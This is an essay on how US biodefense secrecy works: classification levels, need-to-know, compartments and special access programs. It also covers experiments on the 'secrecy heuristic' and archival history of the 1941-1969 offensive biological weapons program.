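# Need-to-know and compartmentalization in national security biodefense

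## How secrecy is organized in US biodefense

Biodefense is government work to prevent, detect and attribute deliberate biological attacks and to treat their victims. In the United States it includes air samplers that collect microbes in cities, vaccine stockpiles, intelligence on other countries' weapons programs, and laboratory studies of what an attacker could do, which specialists call threat characterization. Much of this work is open, and the people who do it publish like other scientists. Some of it involves classified information, which the government restricts by law or executive order because its release could damage national security. Rules limit, item by item, what each person doing classified work may learn.

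### Who does the work

No single agency runs biodefense. The Department of Defense focuses on keeping troops healthy, and the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, develops vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. The Department of Homeland Security joined the effort after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. It launched a network of urban air samplers and set up a laboratory at Fort Detrick for threat characterization and forensic work on attack samples. The Department of Energy contributes its national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons and also have strong biology and modeling groups. The Department of Health and Human Services pays for most of the civilian medical research, largely through the National Institutes of Health. The FBI investigates attacks, and the intelligence agencies monitor foreign programs. Agriculture officials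 protect crops and livestock, and the Environmental Protection Agency handles contaminated buildings and water. In 2004, the National Academies' *Information Restriction and Control Regimes* listed Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and two Pentagon research agencies among the significant sponsors of biodefense research. One of the two Pentagon agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), kept its work unclassified.

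Gerald Epstein, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a House Science subcommittee on March 8, 2007 that classified research was a much smaller portion of the biodefense program than many might suspect. In extracts from the testimony published by the Federation of American Scientists, Epstein also predicted that classified work at Homeland Security would be among the most controversial parts. Epstein wanted biology to keep its strong presumption of openness, because disease kills millions of people every year and any restriction on relevant knowledge could have serious consequences. But Epstein thought this presumption could not be absolute while determined adversaries had a known interest in biological weapons. The testimony is one specialist's judgment from almost twenty years ago, and outsiders have no good way to check the claim about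 classified research because agencies need not publish how much they keep secret.

### The treaty line

Part of the controversy comes from international law. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. Legality therefore depends on purpose and quantity much more than on the organism. For example, a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. President Nixon ended the US offensive program in 1969, and all US work since then must qualify as protective or peaceful.

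Threat characterization is the biodefense work closest to offense, because a laboratory testing a defense may have to make a small amount of the agent it is meant to stop. The National Academies saw no "bright line" between purely defensive and purely offensive uses of biological facilities and knowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations instead, and they widened the list of topics in 1991. The declarations, due by April 15, are meant to cover each country's high-containment laboratories, its biodefense program with the main facilities and funding, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past offensive and defensive programs, and vaccine plants. The commitment is political, not legal, and many governments file nothing. The forms do not require governments to disclose classified results, so a country can declare a program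 and still keep its most sensitive findings secret.

### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for nearly all classified information outside the nuclear field. Its three levels differ only in the harm an official expects from a leak: damage to national security for confidential information, serious damage for secret information, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret information. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, and it must fall into one of eight categories. Those that matter most for biodefense are intelligence sources and methods, scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and installations, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. An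 official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information should not classify it, and one who doubts only the level should choose the lower.

Presidents replace classification orders fairly often. Obama revoked one from 1995 that George W. Bush had amended in 2003, and Obama's own order was still in force in autumn 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that oversees the system, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that White House-led reform talks during 2024 had ended without a new policy. The office's blog has entries past September 2, 2026, but no notice of a successor. On September 18, 2026, Lauren Harper still described a system that rests almost entirely on executive order, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to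 Start*.

Few officials can classify information for the first time. Agencies reported 1,661 such officials, at 19 agencies, to the Information Security Oversight Office for fiscal year 2024. Everyone else who marks a document classifies it "derivatively", either by carrying over the marking from an earlier document or by consulting a classification guide, which lists the secret facts about a subject and the level of each. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the last usable government-wide counts, which are 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, so much depends on how well officials write the guides. When the oversight office examined nine guides from the Commerce and State departments and DARPA in 2024, it found all but one deficient in some required element.

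A clearance is a finding that the government may trust a person with classified information up to a given level. It does not by itself give access to any particular file. Under Obama's order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that they require the specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. In practice, whoever holds the file usually decides whether a person meets that test. An Army virologist with a top secret clearance is not entitled to read top secret reports on another country's laboratories unless the virologist's duties require it.

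Under the need-to-know rule, a spy or a careless employee can give away only what their job required them to know. But whoever holds a piece of information has to guess who else could use it, and those people often cannot ask for it because they do not know it exists. Auditors later found that biodefense agencies were failing to share information with each other.

### Compartments, special access programs and originator control

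Some information gets more protection than its classification level provides. A compartment restricts information about one source, method or program to people on an access list. Newcomers must sign another agreement and attend a briefing (being "read in") before they see anything. Intelligence agencies use compartments mainly to protect sources and methods, the people, devices and techniques through which they obtain intelligence, separately from what the sources report. For example, a report that a foreign laboratory has bought unusual equipment might be secret, while the name of the clerk who passed on the invoice would be in a compartment closed to most of the report's readers.

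A special access program applies stricter access rules to a whole class of information than its level alone would require. Under Obama's order, unless the president authorizes otherwise, only six officials and their principal deputies may create one: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the secretaries of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State. The health secretary is not among them. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable and that the normal rules will not protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small", and the agency head or principal deputy must review each program every year. The agency head may also restrict the oversight office's access and, for an extraordinarily sensitive program, admit only the office's director.

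Originator control governs how a document may be shared after it leaves the agency that wrote it. If the document was written since the order took effect in 2010, an agency that receives it may by default pass its classified information to a third agency without asking, as long as the recipients meet the usual conditions. The originating agency can, however, mark the document to require its consent. Older documents require consent by default. A biodefense official may therefore hold a report, know which colleague in another department needs it, and still have to ask the originating agency for permission to share it.

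Controlled unclassified information is material that is not classified but that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, such as personal data, company secrets and law enforcement files. No one needs a clearance to read it. Obama created the category in 2010 to replace the various labels that agencies had invented for themselves, and the replacement has gone slowly. At the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, half of the agencies it tracks had a finished policy. Defense, Energy and Homeland Security did, but the health department did not. The CIA expected to finish at the end of 2026 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence at the end of 2029. Agencies that share the job of biodefense have therefore been handling sensitive unclassified papers under different rules. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed legislation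 that would let the defense secretary withhold controlled unclassified information from the public, as CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. This would give the unclassified label some of the effect of classification.

### Biology is open unless someone classifies it

Nuclear weapons data come under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the act, information about nuclear weapons is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding so, even if a private researcher worked it out with private money. Obama's order does not change these rules.

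Research results in biology are open until an official with the proper authority classifies them, and the official can do so only if the government owns or controls the work, which in practice means work by government laboratories and contractors. The National Academies found one exception that could affect the life sciences, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government put a secrecy order on a patent application, including one from a private inventor.

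The National Academies gave a largely physical reason for treating the two fields so differently. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to get, so secrecy about design adds to an existing barrier, and few civilians lose by it. In biology, the same basic science serves medicine and weapons, and many laboratories could make enough of a pathogen to do harm. Biology also has far more papers to police. The American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals alone were publishing 6,000 a year, while the leading cryptography journal published about 20, and cryptographers often let the National Security Agency see their papers before publication. Widely usable knowledge is harder to keep secret, but it also gives security officials a stronger reason to want secrecy, so the comparison is not a simple argument for openness.

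The main policy on university research is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. Earlier that decade, the Defense Department had tried to keep foreign students and scientists away from some technical information in classrooms and at conferences, and the National Academy of Sciences had responded with a report arguing that openness in science does more for security in the long run. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006) reproduces the core of the directive. The products of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and where national security requires control, the mechanism is classification. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary or industrial development.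 Agencies should decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant, and should review their grants periodically. They may not informally restrict publication of unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

Obama's order also prohibits officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". How much this protects depends on how officials interpret "clearly". A study of how a soil microbe digests cellulose is protected. But an official could argue that a study of why one strain of anthrax is deadlier than another is clearly related to national security, even though it is also basic science.

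The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper on weak points in the milk supply despite the health department's objections. Stewart Simonson, the department's head of emergency preparedness, regretted the decision and warned that if the journal was wrong, the department would have to deal with the consequences. The Congressional Research Service, which recounts the episode, thought it unclear whether classification would work in fields with no history of it, or whether scientists in those fields would accept it.

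President George W. Bush gave the heads of three civilian agencies the power to classify information up to the secret level: the health secretary in December 2001, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in May 2002 and the agriculture secretary in September 2002. The National Academies expected all three agencies to delegate the power to subordinates, as agencies that had held it longer had done.

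### An invented case: the detector that misses

Suppose a scientist at a government laboratory, who has no authority to classify anything, finds that a field detector misses some samples. If a classification guide covers the detector's failures, the scientist marks the notes as the guide directs. If no guide does, Obama's order requires the scientist to protect the notes as though they were classified and send them promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify them.

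An official there decides that the finding reveals a vulnerability and classifies it as secret, with a declassification date normally within ten years. The laboratory then writes a report and marks each portion with its own classification, because the fact that the detector fails, the cause of the failure and the reason for looking for it do not all need the same protection.

The fact is shared most widely. Detector operators and the people who plan the response to an alarm need it. A city health officer with a clearance can have it, since the order allows agencies to share with state and local health bodies. An uncleared colleague cannot, but may get an unclassified instruction, without explanation, to run a second test whenever the detector reads negative.

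Knowing the cause would help an attacker much more, and only the laboratory team, the engineers who will repair the design, and the manager who pays them have a use for it. The health officer can do the job without it and so has no need-to-know, regardless of clearance. Even if every piece of the explanation is already in published papers, an official can classify the compilation if together the pieces reveal something damaging that none of them reveals alone.

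The fewest people know where the concern came from. The laboratory tested those particular samples because an intelligence agency, acting on a report from someone abroad, asked it to. That person's identity is in a compartment. The scientist may have received only a list of samples, and the laboratory's director may know that there was a report but not who made it. The report also carries an originator-control marking, so the director needs the intelligence agency's agreement before telling the health department why the repair is urgent. The agency's officers know how reliable the source is but may never learn what was wrong with the detector.

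In an emergency that poses an imminent threat to life, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible to receive it, even if it carries an originator-control marking. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and must promptly tell the originator. The information stays classified after it is disclosed.

Now suppose a university microbiologist buys the same detector on the open market, tests it with a private foundation's money and finds the same flaw. The work is outside the government's control, so no official can classify it, and the microbiologist may publish. The laboratory's report stays secret until someone with authority declassifies it, and the laboratory's scientists may have to keep quiet about the flaw even after it appears in a journal.

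## Theory and experiments on how secret work shapes views of sharing

The laboratory scientist and the university microbiologist in the detector case know the same fact, but only one of them is allowed to talk about it. After some years in their jobs, they may also disagree about whether such facts should be public. Critics of secrecy think the rules make cleared people more cautious than the danger warrants. People who do the work tend to answer that they have seen dangers outsiders have not. Or cautious people may choose this work in the first place, in which case the rules may not have changed anyone's mind.

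### What a mistake costs

Officials who release harmful information can lose their clearance or job or, in the worst cases, go to prison. They usually face no consequences for withholding useful information, because the people who could have used it rarely find out. Obama's order provides for sanctions against people who wrongly classify information as well as those who wrongly disclose it, but leaks are much easier to notice than wrongful classification.

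*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 paper, applies this argument to government computer systems. A software company with competitors gains from being open about its code, because buyers trust code that other people have tested. But government staff see the risk of a leak and gain nothing by sharing. The scientist with the faulty detector is in much the same position. Warning other laboratories might save them wasted work, but the scientist would not be rewarded for it and might be investigated.

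In the 1990s the Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up to study government secrecy, held extensive hearings and concluded that the system was broken. It wanted a law requiring officials who classify information to consider the possible damage from disclosure, the public interest in release, how vulnerable the information really was, and the long-term cost of keeping it secret (National Security Archive, 2016). The present order does not require officials to estimate the harm of keeping information secret.

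Tom Blanton says the system contains "every incentive to keep things secret". He directs the National Security Archive, a group at George Washington University that regularly sues agencies for their records, so one would expect him to be critical. Incentives also explain what people do better than what they believe. A virologist might withhold results for twenty years while privately thinking the rule foolish, and an outsider could not tell that virologist from one who had come to agree with the rule.

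### Access as a mark of standing

Intelligence agencies have been secretive from the start. The National Intelligence University (2021), the agencies' own graduate school, describes how they had to develop quickly to deal with the Soviet Union and became a closed system that depended on secret collection. In such a system, being on an access list shows colleagues that someone matters, so anyone who argues for releasing the material is, in effect, arguing to reduce the status that access gives.

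It is plausible that intelligence writers add highly classified material to make their reports look exclusive, but the evidence is thin. In a comment on *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013), a reader signing as Ken claimed that writers routinely do this, including a snippet at the highest classification they can whether or not the report needs it. The snippet raises the classification of the whole document. Because the comment is an anonymous anecdote, it shows only that someone suspects the practice.

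In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) sorts secrets by how many people know they exist, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Outsiders know that the government is keeping a shallow secret from them, whereas a small group of "similarly situated officials" hides even the existence of a deep secret. The city health officer who knows that the detector fails, but not why, is outside a shallow secret and can press for more information. Because people can't press for a file they have never heard of, only those on a deep secret's access list can argue for sharing it, and they probably have similar training and certainly face the same penalties.

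### Harmless facts that might combine

Obama's rule on compilations rests on the idea that individually harmless facts can do damage when combined, which specialists call the aggregation argument or the mosaic theory. Cautious officials can extend this idea and withhold a harmless fact because an adversary might later combine it with others.

*Removing Knowledge*, by the historian of science Peter Galison (2004), gives examples of secrecy in the US nuclear program. The government kept the price of highly enriched uranium secret until 1955. The price was about $25,000 a kilogram, compared with about $40 for ordinary uranium metal, and presumably gave clues to how the government made the enriched uranium. The program also released its work on electromagnetic uranium separation in stages. In 1946 it released the physics of electrical discharges in a vacuum, and in 1947 the theory and experiments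 behind the separation itself, without production details. By 1952 scientists could publish engineering designs for a single separating unit, provided they did not reveal the main remaining secret, that it was part of the production plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Galison calls classification an "antiepistemology" because it concerns how to cover and obscure knowledge, whereas epistemology concerns how to uncover and secure it. Under a Pentagon handbook that Galison quotes, classifiers find out what is already in print and what foreign governments know, estimate the "net national advantage" of secrecy, and then look for the things "that really make this effort work". A good classifier therefore has to understand a technology almost as well as the people who built it.

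Galison thinks that classifying information by removing single facts cannot succeed, even when classifiers do it well. Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to reduce language to isolated statements of fact, and failed because facts depend on theories and on one another. Classifiers face the same difficulty, which Galison compares to making a picture unreadable by removing its vital pixels one by one. To be safe, they also remove the neighboring facts, and then the neighbors of those. Eventually they close whole fields, and the secret paper costs too much to guard. Galison estimates that agencies classified about 330 million pages in 2001 alone.

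Withholding research can also reveal information. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists agreed to stop publishing on fission. Galison considers this a success, because German scientists spent the war struggling with heavy water when graphite would have worked much better. But in *Peter Galison*, an interview with Cohen, he also pointed out that the Germans learned a great deal from the sudden absence of fission articles.

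The aggregation argument, that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined, could apply to almost any fact about a pathogen. Anyone who wants to release a fact would have to rule out dangerous combinations with files they are not allowed to open. Compartments make this worse. Galison reports that need-to-know keeps classifiers in different fields from talking to each other, so each field develops its own habits of hiding information. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge who wrote a long study of classification for the Department of Energy, complained that it had no underlying principles. He looked for some in trade-secret law and cited the Coca-Cola recipe as a model of a well-kept secret.

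The argument is strongest when combining the information is the hard part. In an exchange published by the Federation of American Scientists, the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims defended secrecy for some analysis based entirely on open sources. Sims wrote that the value of such work is the advantage it gives, and that "edges disappear if you give them away". If a biodefense analyst spends a year working out from published papers which vaccine a modified virus could defeat, releasing the analysis would save an attacker that year. This is a much stronger reason to guard the finished analysis than to guard each paper that went into it.

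### Experiments on the secrecy heuristic

Anyone who has read a secret file can assume that an outside critic would think differently after reading it. This is sometimes true, and the critic cannot check. Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether people think better of information simply because they are told it was secret.

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) proposed that people use a rule of thumb that infers quality from secrecy. They ran three experiments at the University of Colorado. In the first, according to the abstract, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

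The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. They took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to block a sale of fighter jets between two other countries. The researchers told each participant that one paper had once been classified and the other had always been public. According to the researchers, whom Schneier quotes, most people found the paper described as once classified more accurate and better reasoned. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the papers' real merits cannot explain the result.

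The third experiment used a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some participants that the memo had been secret and for the council's exclusive use, and told others that it had always been public. The first group rated it more useful, important and accurate, and judged the council's decisions wiser, although everyone had read the same memo.

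The effect was modest. Melonie Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports that participants in the second experiment rated the quality of secret information 7.46 on average and public information 6.93, a gap of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 11, or 5 percent of the scale. Richey also reports that all three experiments produced results significant at the 5 percent level, although she prints the p-value for the half-point gap as 0.24, evidently a slip for 0.024. People who rated the information higher also tended to rate the decision higher, with a correlation of 0.41 and a p-value of 0.003. That correlation and p-value imply a small sample of roughly 50 people.

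The result could also mean that participants marked the public document down, since they compared a "secret" label with a "public" one. Several of Schneier's readers said they would do this because officials write more frankly when they do not expect the public to read the document. In that case, the participants were showing a fairly sensible distrust of public relations.

A commenter on Richey's post, signing as Dick Heuer, the name of a retired CIA officer known for work on analysts' mental errors, raised a different objection. Heuer wrote that a preference for secret information is a bias only if it usually leads people astray, and that nobody had shown classified reports to be less accurate than newspaper stories about the same events. Kristan Wheaton, who runs the blog, replied that the experiments held the information constant and changed only the label. Both points are sound, since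 preferring secret reports may be a good habit on average and still mislead people about a particular report. Another commenter added that the habit works only while secret information tends to be more reliable, and that this connection weakens when officials classify too much.

In biodefense, a high classification level is not evidence that information is true. An unreliable informant's rumor about a foreign laboratory may be classified top secret because disclosing it would endanger the informant.

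### From volunteers to cleared experts

The Colorado experiments tested ordinary volunteers on subjects they knew little about. According to Petréa Mitchell, a reader of Schneier's who had gone through the full paper, the researchers chose obscure topics because they expected people to have firm opinions about familiar ones. A microbiologist reading a secret report on anthrax can judge it against extensive background knowledge, and may pay less attention to the secrecy label. But someone who handles secret files every day may also have learned to trust them more.

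Two studies of people in the intelligence profession, both summarized in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), had different results. In a 2019 study, Pedersen and Jansen presented invented scenarios to intelligence students and working professionals, who gave secret information more weight than open information. The effect disappeared with simpler problems. Mandel and colleagues found no such effect among professional analysts who saw only ratings of the information, in the NATO format, and none of its content.

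So the heuristic probably affects some professionals some of the time, and more often when a problem is complicated. That is a concern for biodefense, where judging a threat can mean combining genetics, weather, manufacturing and a guess about someone's intentions. But neither study tested biodefense scientists, and all these experiments measured trust in information, not willingness to share it. Someone who overrates a secret report might guard it more closely, or might be more eager for colleagues to read it.

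In an interview with the University of Chicago Law School, a scholar who had studied lawsuits over national security records said that only about 5 or 6 percent succeed, and suggested that judges may share the secrecy heuristic. However, judges also defer to the government because the law requires them to and because they know they are not weapons experts.

### The professionals' own case

In 2004, the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community* by James Petro, a graduate student at the Joint Military Intelligence College. Petro argued that discoveries in the life sciences would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed for a biological weapon faster than security agencies could keep track.

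One reason for caution is that a published method can't be withdrawn. Petro lists papers from the early 2000s that had alarmed people. Australian researchers had accidentally made mousepox more virulent, a team at Stony Brook in New York had built infectious poliovirus from artificial DNA, and researchers in Germany had found a way to reconstitute Ebola virus from DNA without a sample of the virus. An agency that wrongly withholds such a method can release it later, but it can't undo a wrong release. Even an official with no bias and no career to protect therefore has a reason to be cautious.

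How strong this reason is depends on how much harm waiting does and how long the secret would last anyway. Galison describes how classifiers distinguish subjective from objective secrets. A subjective secret, such as the hour of an attack, is short, arbitrary and soon out of date. An objective secret is closer to a fact of nature, and anyone with enough skill and equipment who asks the right question can find it. A laboratory method is an objective secret, so secrecy can delay its spread but not prevent it. Publishing a method also doesn't by itself give readers the ability to carry it out. Galison includes skilled operators and graduate students, along with journal articles, among the things that spread a technology. If much of the skill lies with people, withholding a paper protects less than it seems to, and publishing one gives away less.

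A list of weaknesses is more immediately useful to an attacker because it takes little skill to read. According to Petro, the National Academies agreed to remove a chapter from a 2002 study of attacks on agriculture after its authors and the Department of Agriculture concluded that the chapter would help people with bad intentions. Gerald Epstein proposed taking a closer look at any paper you would not want someone to find in a cave in Afghanistan "with sections highlighted in yellow."

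But others besides the attacker can use such a list. *Strictly Confidential*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that officials who restrict information cut themselves off from a huge community of scientists and engineers. The version in Foreign Policy gives the example of Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja of Stanford, who in 2005 published an analysis of how well the government's fingerprint checks on foreign visitors worked. Wein also co-wrote the milk-supply paper that the health department had wanted to stop. One agency can benefit from an outsider's unpaid scrutiny while another regards the same person as a danger. A short period of secrecy can make sense for a weakness that engineers can fix in a month, but if nobody plans to fix it, secrecy mostly protects the people responsible.

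Petro does not discuss human sources, but an article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, counts protecting sources and methods among the main purposes of secrecy. If a government publishes a report based on an invoice from a foreign laboratory, the laboratory can work out who had seen the invoice. The clerk who passed it on may go to prison, and other people in the same position will decide not to help. The professionals' case for secrecy is strongest here, because no outside scientist could rediscover the clerk's name by experiment and medicine loses nothing by not knowing it. But the contents of a report often point to its source, so protecting one name can mean withholding pages of biological information.

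### Testing the two accounts

Both accounts predict that people with security clearances will be more cautious about sharing than university biologists. If the caution comes from knowledge of real danger, it should concentrate on methods, unrepaired weaknesses and sources, whereas caution that comes from penalties, status and habit should extend to harmless facts.

Petro's article fits the first account better. After describing the dangers, Petro wrote that general federal restriction of the life sciences would be impractical and "could be disastrous". Early nuclear physics was a young field with a handful of experts, and the government could bring most of them into government work. Biology had tens of thousands of researchers around the world, and its findings depended on each other, so removing one could damage unexpected fields. This reverses the aggregation argument, because the connections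 that let an attacker combine facts also let a vaccine developer combine them. Petro favored reviewing a small number of worrying papers and wanted the intelligence agencies to tell biologists more, including unclassified data on how dangerous agents behave. In return, the agencies might get better recruits and tips about suspicious foreign researchers asking for materials.

Petro was still a student, however, and was writing to win biologists over. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, was a more experienced insider. The National Security Archive cites his view that excessive secrecy and compartmentalization had harmed the care of the nuclear stockpile, and that the government's overreaction to alleged security breaches had made the laboratories less effective. So a long career in secret work does not lead everyone to defend it. But former directors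 can voice such criticism at little risk, while their juniors may agree but keep quiet.

There is also evidence for the second account. Galison lists expensive military projects that secrecy helped keep going after they had become unworkable, including the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, on which the government spent $2.7 billion. Outside reviewers might have stopped them sooner. The Just Security essay *Does Pervasive Secrecy Impede Intelligence Collection?* describes intelligence agencies as uninterested in finding out how secrecy affects their own work. If that is right, officials may sincerely believe that secrecy protects the country without ever having compared its benefits with its harms.

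Neither account considers what kind of people take these jobs. The closest evidence is about private secrets. In *Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy*, a study of about 220 people, those who habitually hide personal information scored 3.70 on a measure of favorable attitudes to secrecy, compared with 3.30 for those who seldom do, a fairly large gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. People who are discreet about their own lives may well be less put off by a job with a nondisclosure agreement, though the study did not test that.

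To separate selection from the effects of the work, researchers would have to question the same people before they received a clearance and again some years later, along with similar scientists who never held one. They would also have to track those who quit. Petro noted that the intelligence agencies had long struggled to keep a core of biologists. If most of those who leave want to publish, the remaining group will become more cautious every year even if no one in it changes their mind.

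## Archival evidence from the offensive weapons program, 1941 to 1969

The United States worked on biological weapons from the Second World War until 1969. People in the program argued about secrecy in private letters, many of which survive in open archives. These letters are better evidence of motives than an experiment with volunteers, because the writers had real secrets to keep and did not expect strangers to read their mail. In *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, the historian William Vogel (2021) drew on the papers of leading scientists, the National Academy of Sciences and the bacteriologists' professional society. Papers left to libraries tend to come from senior people, so such collections contain less evidence about junior staff.

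### A secret committee and its recruits

In the fall of 1941, before the United States entered World War II, members of the National Academy of Sciences began secretly helping the military find out whether germs could serve as weapons. The Academy was a civilian body, but its committee adopted the War Department's classification system. Everyone it cleared received a copy of the Espionage Act of 1917 to read and sign.

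E. B. Fred, a bacteriologist at the University of Wisconsin, led the committee. His colleague Ira Baldwin, who studied soil bacteria, knew that Fred kept traveling to Washington but not why. In 1942 an Army colonel invited Baldwin to a meeting about a matter of national importance but, according to HistoryNet, gave no specifics. At the meeting, in early December, Baldwin learned what the Academy had been doing. Many of those present doubted that anyone could grow dangerous microbes in bulk. Baldwin thought it could be done, and a few weeks later the military put him in charge of the effort.

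Baldwin chose a small National Guard airfield outside Frederick, Maryland, far enough from Washington for safety and secrecy but close enough for officials to visit. The site became Camp Detrick in 1943 and Fort Detrick in 1956. Thousands of people worked there by the end of the war. The Allies never used a biological weapon, and many of Detrick's projects were unfinished when Japan surrendered.

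The Academy's scientists looked for staff among people they already knew. A 1943 list of candidates shows that three advisers had the name of Wisconsin biochemist Karl Paul Link held back. A biographer remembered Link as flamboyant and outspokenly liberal, and Vogel suspects that this counted against him. The FBI then investigated the candidates the scientists had agreed on. It delayed Roger Adams, a conservative chemist, for months because it confused him with another Professor Adams, whom it suspected of communist sympathies.

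The Detrick staff's later loyalty to the secrecy rules does not show that secret work made them cautious, because friends and investigators had screened them before they learned any secrets. The work may instead have attracted people who were already cautious. The screening was imperfect, since Theodor Rosebury, a left-leaning microbiologist at Columbia University, received a clearance and later became the program's best-known critic.

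### Wartime rules

Workers at Detrick could not give blood and had to clear any medical treatment with the camp's doctors, because the enemy might have learned what the camp was studying from an unusual infection or immunity. The Army also had at least some workers sign a paper allowing it to bury them secretly if a weapons agent killed them. No one at Detrick died of a laboratory infection during the war.

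Scientists developing a cattle disease vaccine on Grosse Île, an island in the St. Lawrence River in Quebec, asked for a telephone scrambler. Officials refused because experts could break the device and people who trusted it would talk too freely. Fred advised the team to use an ordinary telephone and avoid secret subjects. Vogel reads this as a sign that officials worried more about people breaking the secrecy rules than about the enemy learning secrets. But the officials were right about the scrambler, which German intelligence had broken by the fall of 1941.

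I. Forest Huddleson's case is a clearer example of the rules failing. Scientists normally hide unfinished work from rivals until they can publish it, but the wartime program required them to share it in regular reports without being able to publish and claim the credit. Huddleson, at Michigan State, had developed a vaccine against brucellosis, an infection people catch from livestock. He supplied finished doses but not enough detail for anyone else to make them. When the Army gave his project to a rival at Detrick in 1944, he hinted that he would withhold the vaccine too unless he was assured of sole credit after the war. The Army's official history still did not include his method in 1947. Everyone involved had a clearance and a need-to-know, but Huddleson withheld the details to protect his career.

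### The Merck report

In January 1946 the War Department told the public that the program existed by releasing a report by George Merck, a pharmaceutical executive who had led the wartime research agency. The report was only a few pages long, whereas the Smyth report, the government's 1945 account of the physics of the atomic bomb, was a book.

After the Merck report, officials said almost nothing. Vogel calls the weapons program "a kind of open secret", because people knew in theory that it existed but could not discuss it in detail. In David Pozen's terms, a deep secret had become a shallow one. Critics could now ask questions, but they had very little to ask about. They first had to establish what the government was doing, whereas opponents of the hydrogen bomb could argue about its likely power.

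Laboratory results became public much sooner than policy did. Declassified papers from the wartime work began to appear in 1946 and 1947. Time reported that Rosebury's team at Detrick, which had worked in secret for 22 months, published its findings in a book, *Experimental Air-Borne Infection*, that anyone could buy for $4.

According to Vogel, classification policy in the 1950s aimed mainly to hide what the military could actually do and to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that the country was developing biological weapons. Censors often released a scientific result if its authors removed any sign of what it was for. Neither knowledge of real danger nor fear of punishment fully explains this practice.

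Embarrassment was clearly a reason for secrecy in at least one case. In February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of spreading disease among their troops, partly with infected insects. The United States denied it, and Vogel thinks the program almost certainly could not have carried out such attacks. But Detrick had a small research project on insects that carry disease. Officials falsely denied the project existed, and it became one of the program's most closely guarded secrets.

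### Loosening some rules and tightening others

Baldwin returned to Wisconsin in 1945 but advised the military on biological weapons for almost 25 years. To protect his profession, he pressed the military to let Detrick's scientists publish more and tried to keep biological warfare out of public discussion. Scientists who could not publish would have trouble finding jobs elsewhere, which made Detrick less attractive to recruits. He feared that public alarm might lead Congress to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act and make microbiology research secret from the moment it was produced. He wrote in 1949 that publicity about the atomic bomb had put physicists everywhere in "a very unfortunate situation with respect to security."

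In May 1947, Stuart Mudd of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a resolution on biological warfare at the annual meeting of the Society of American Bacteriologists, the main professional body. The group that drafted it, which included the geneticist Salvador Luria, wrote that biological warfare endangered civilization and was even harder to control than atomic warfare. The society's president, Thomas Francis, sent the resolution to a committee of five, two of whom had done wartime research for Detrick. One of them, J. Howard Mueller of Harvard, called the comparison with the atomic bomb "quite ridiculous", and the resolution never reached a vote. A few months later, an international congress of microbiologists in Copenhagen, which Mudd and Luria attended, condemned biological warfare research by acclamation.

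Walter Nungester, the other Detrick veteran on the committee, became the society's president in 1951. He was one of the weapons program's most enthusiastic supporters, but he also wanted more openness about it. He proposed telling 4,000 or 5,000 doctors and bacteriologists about secret field trials because he thought informed colleagues would demand a bigger program. Baldwin objected that this would give useful information to potential enemies. Nungester replied that the Russians could already work out the general picture from published sources, and that only American civilians were uninformed. He wrote that secrecy and security "are not always synonymous." He dropped the plan around the time of the Korean accusations.

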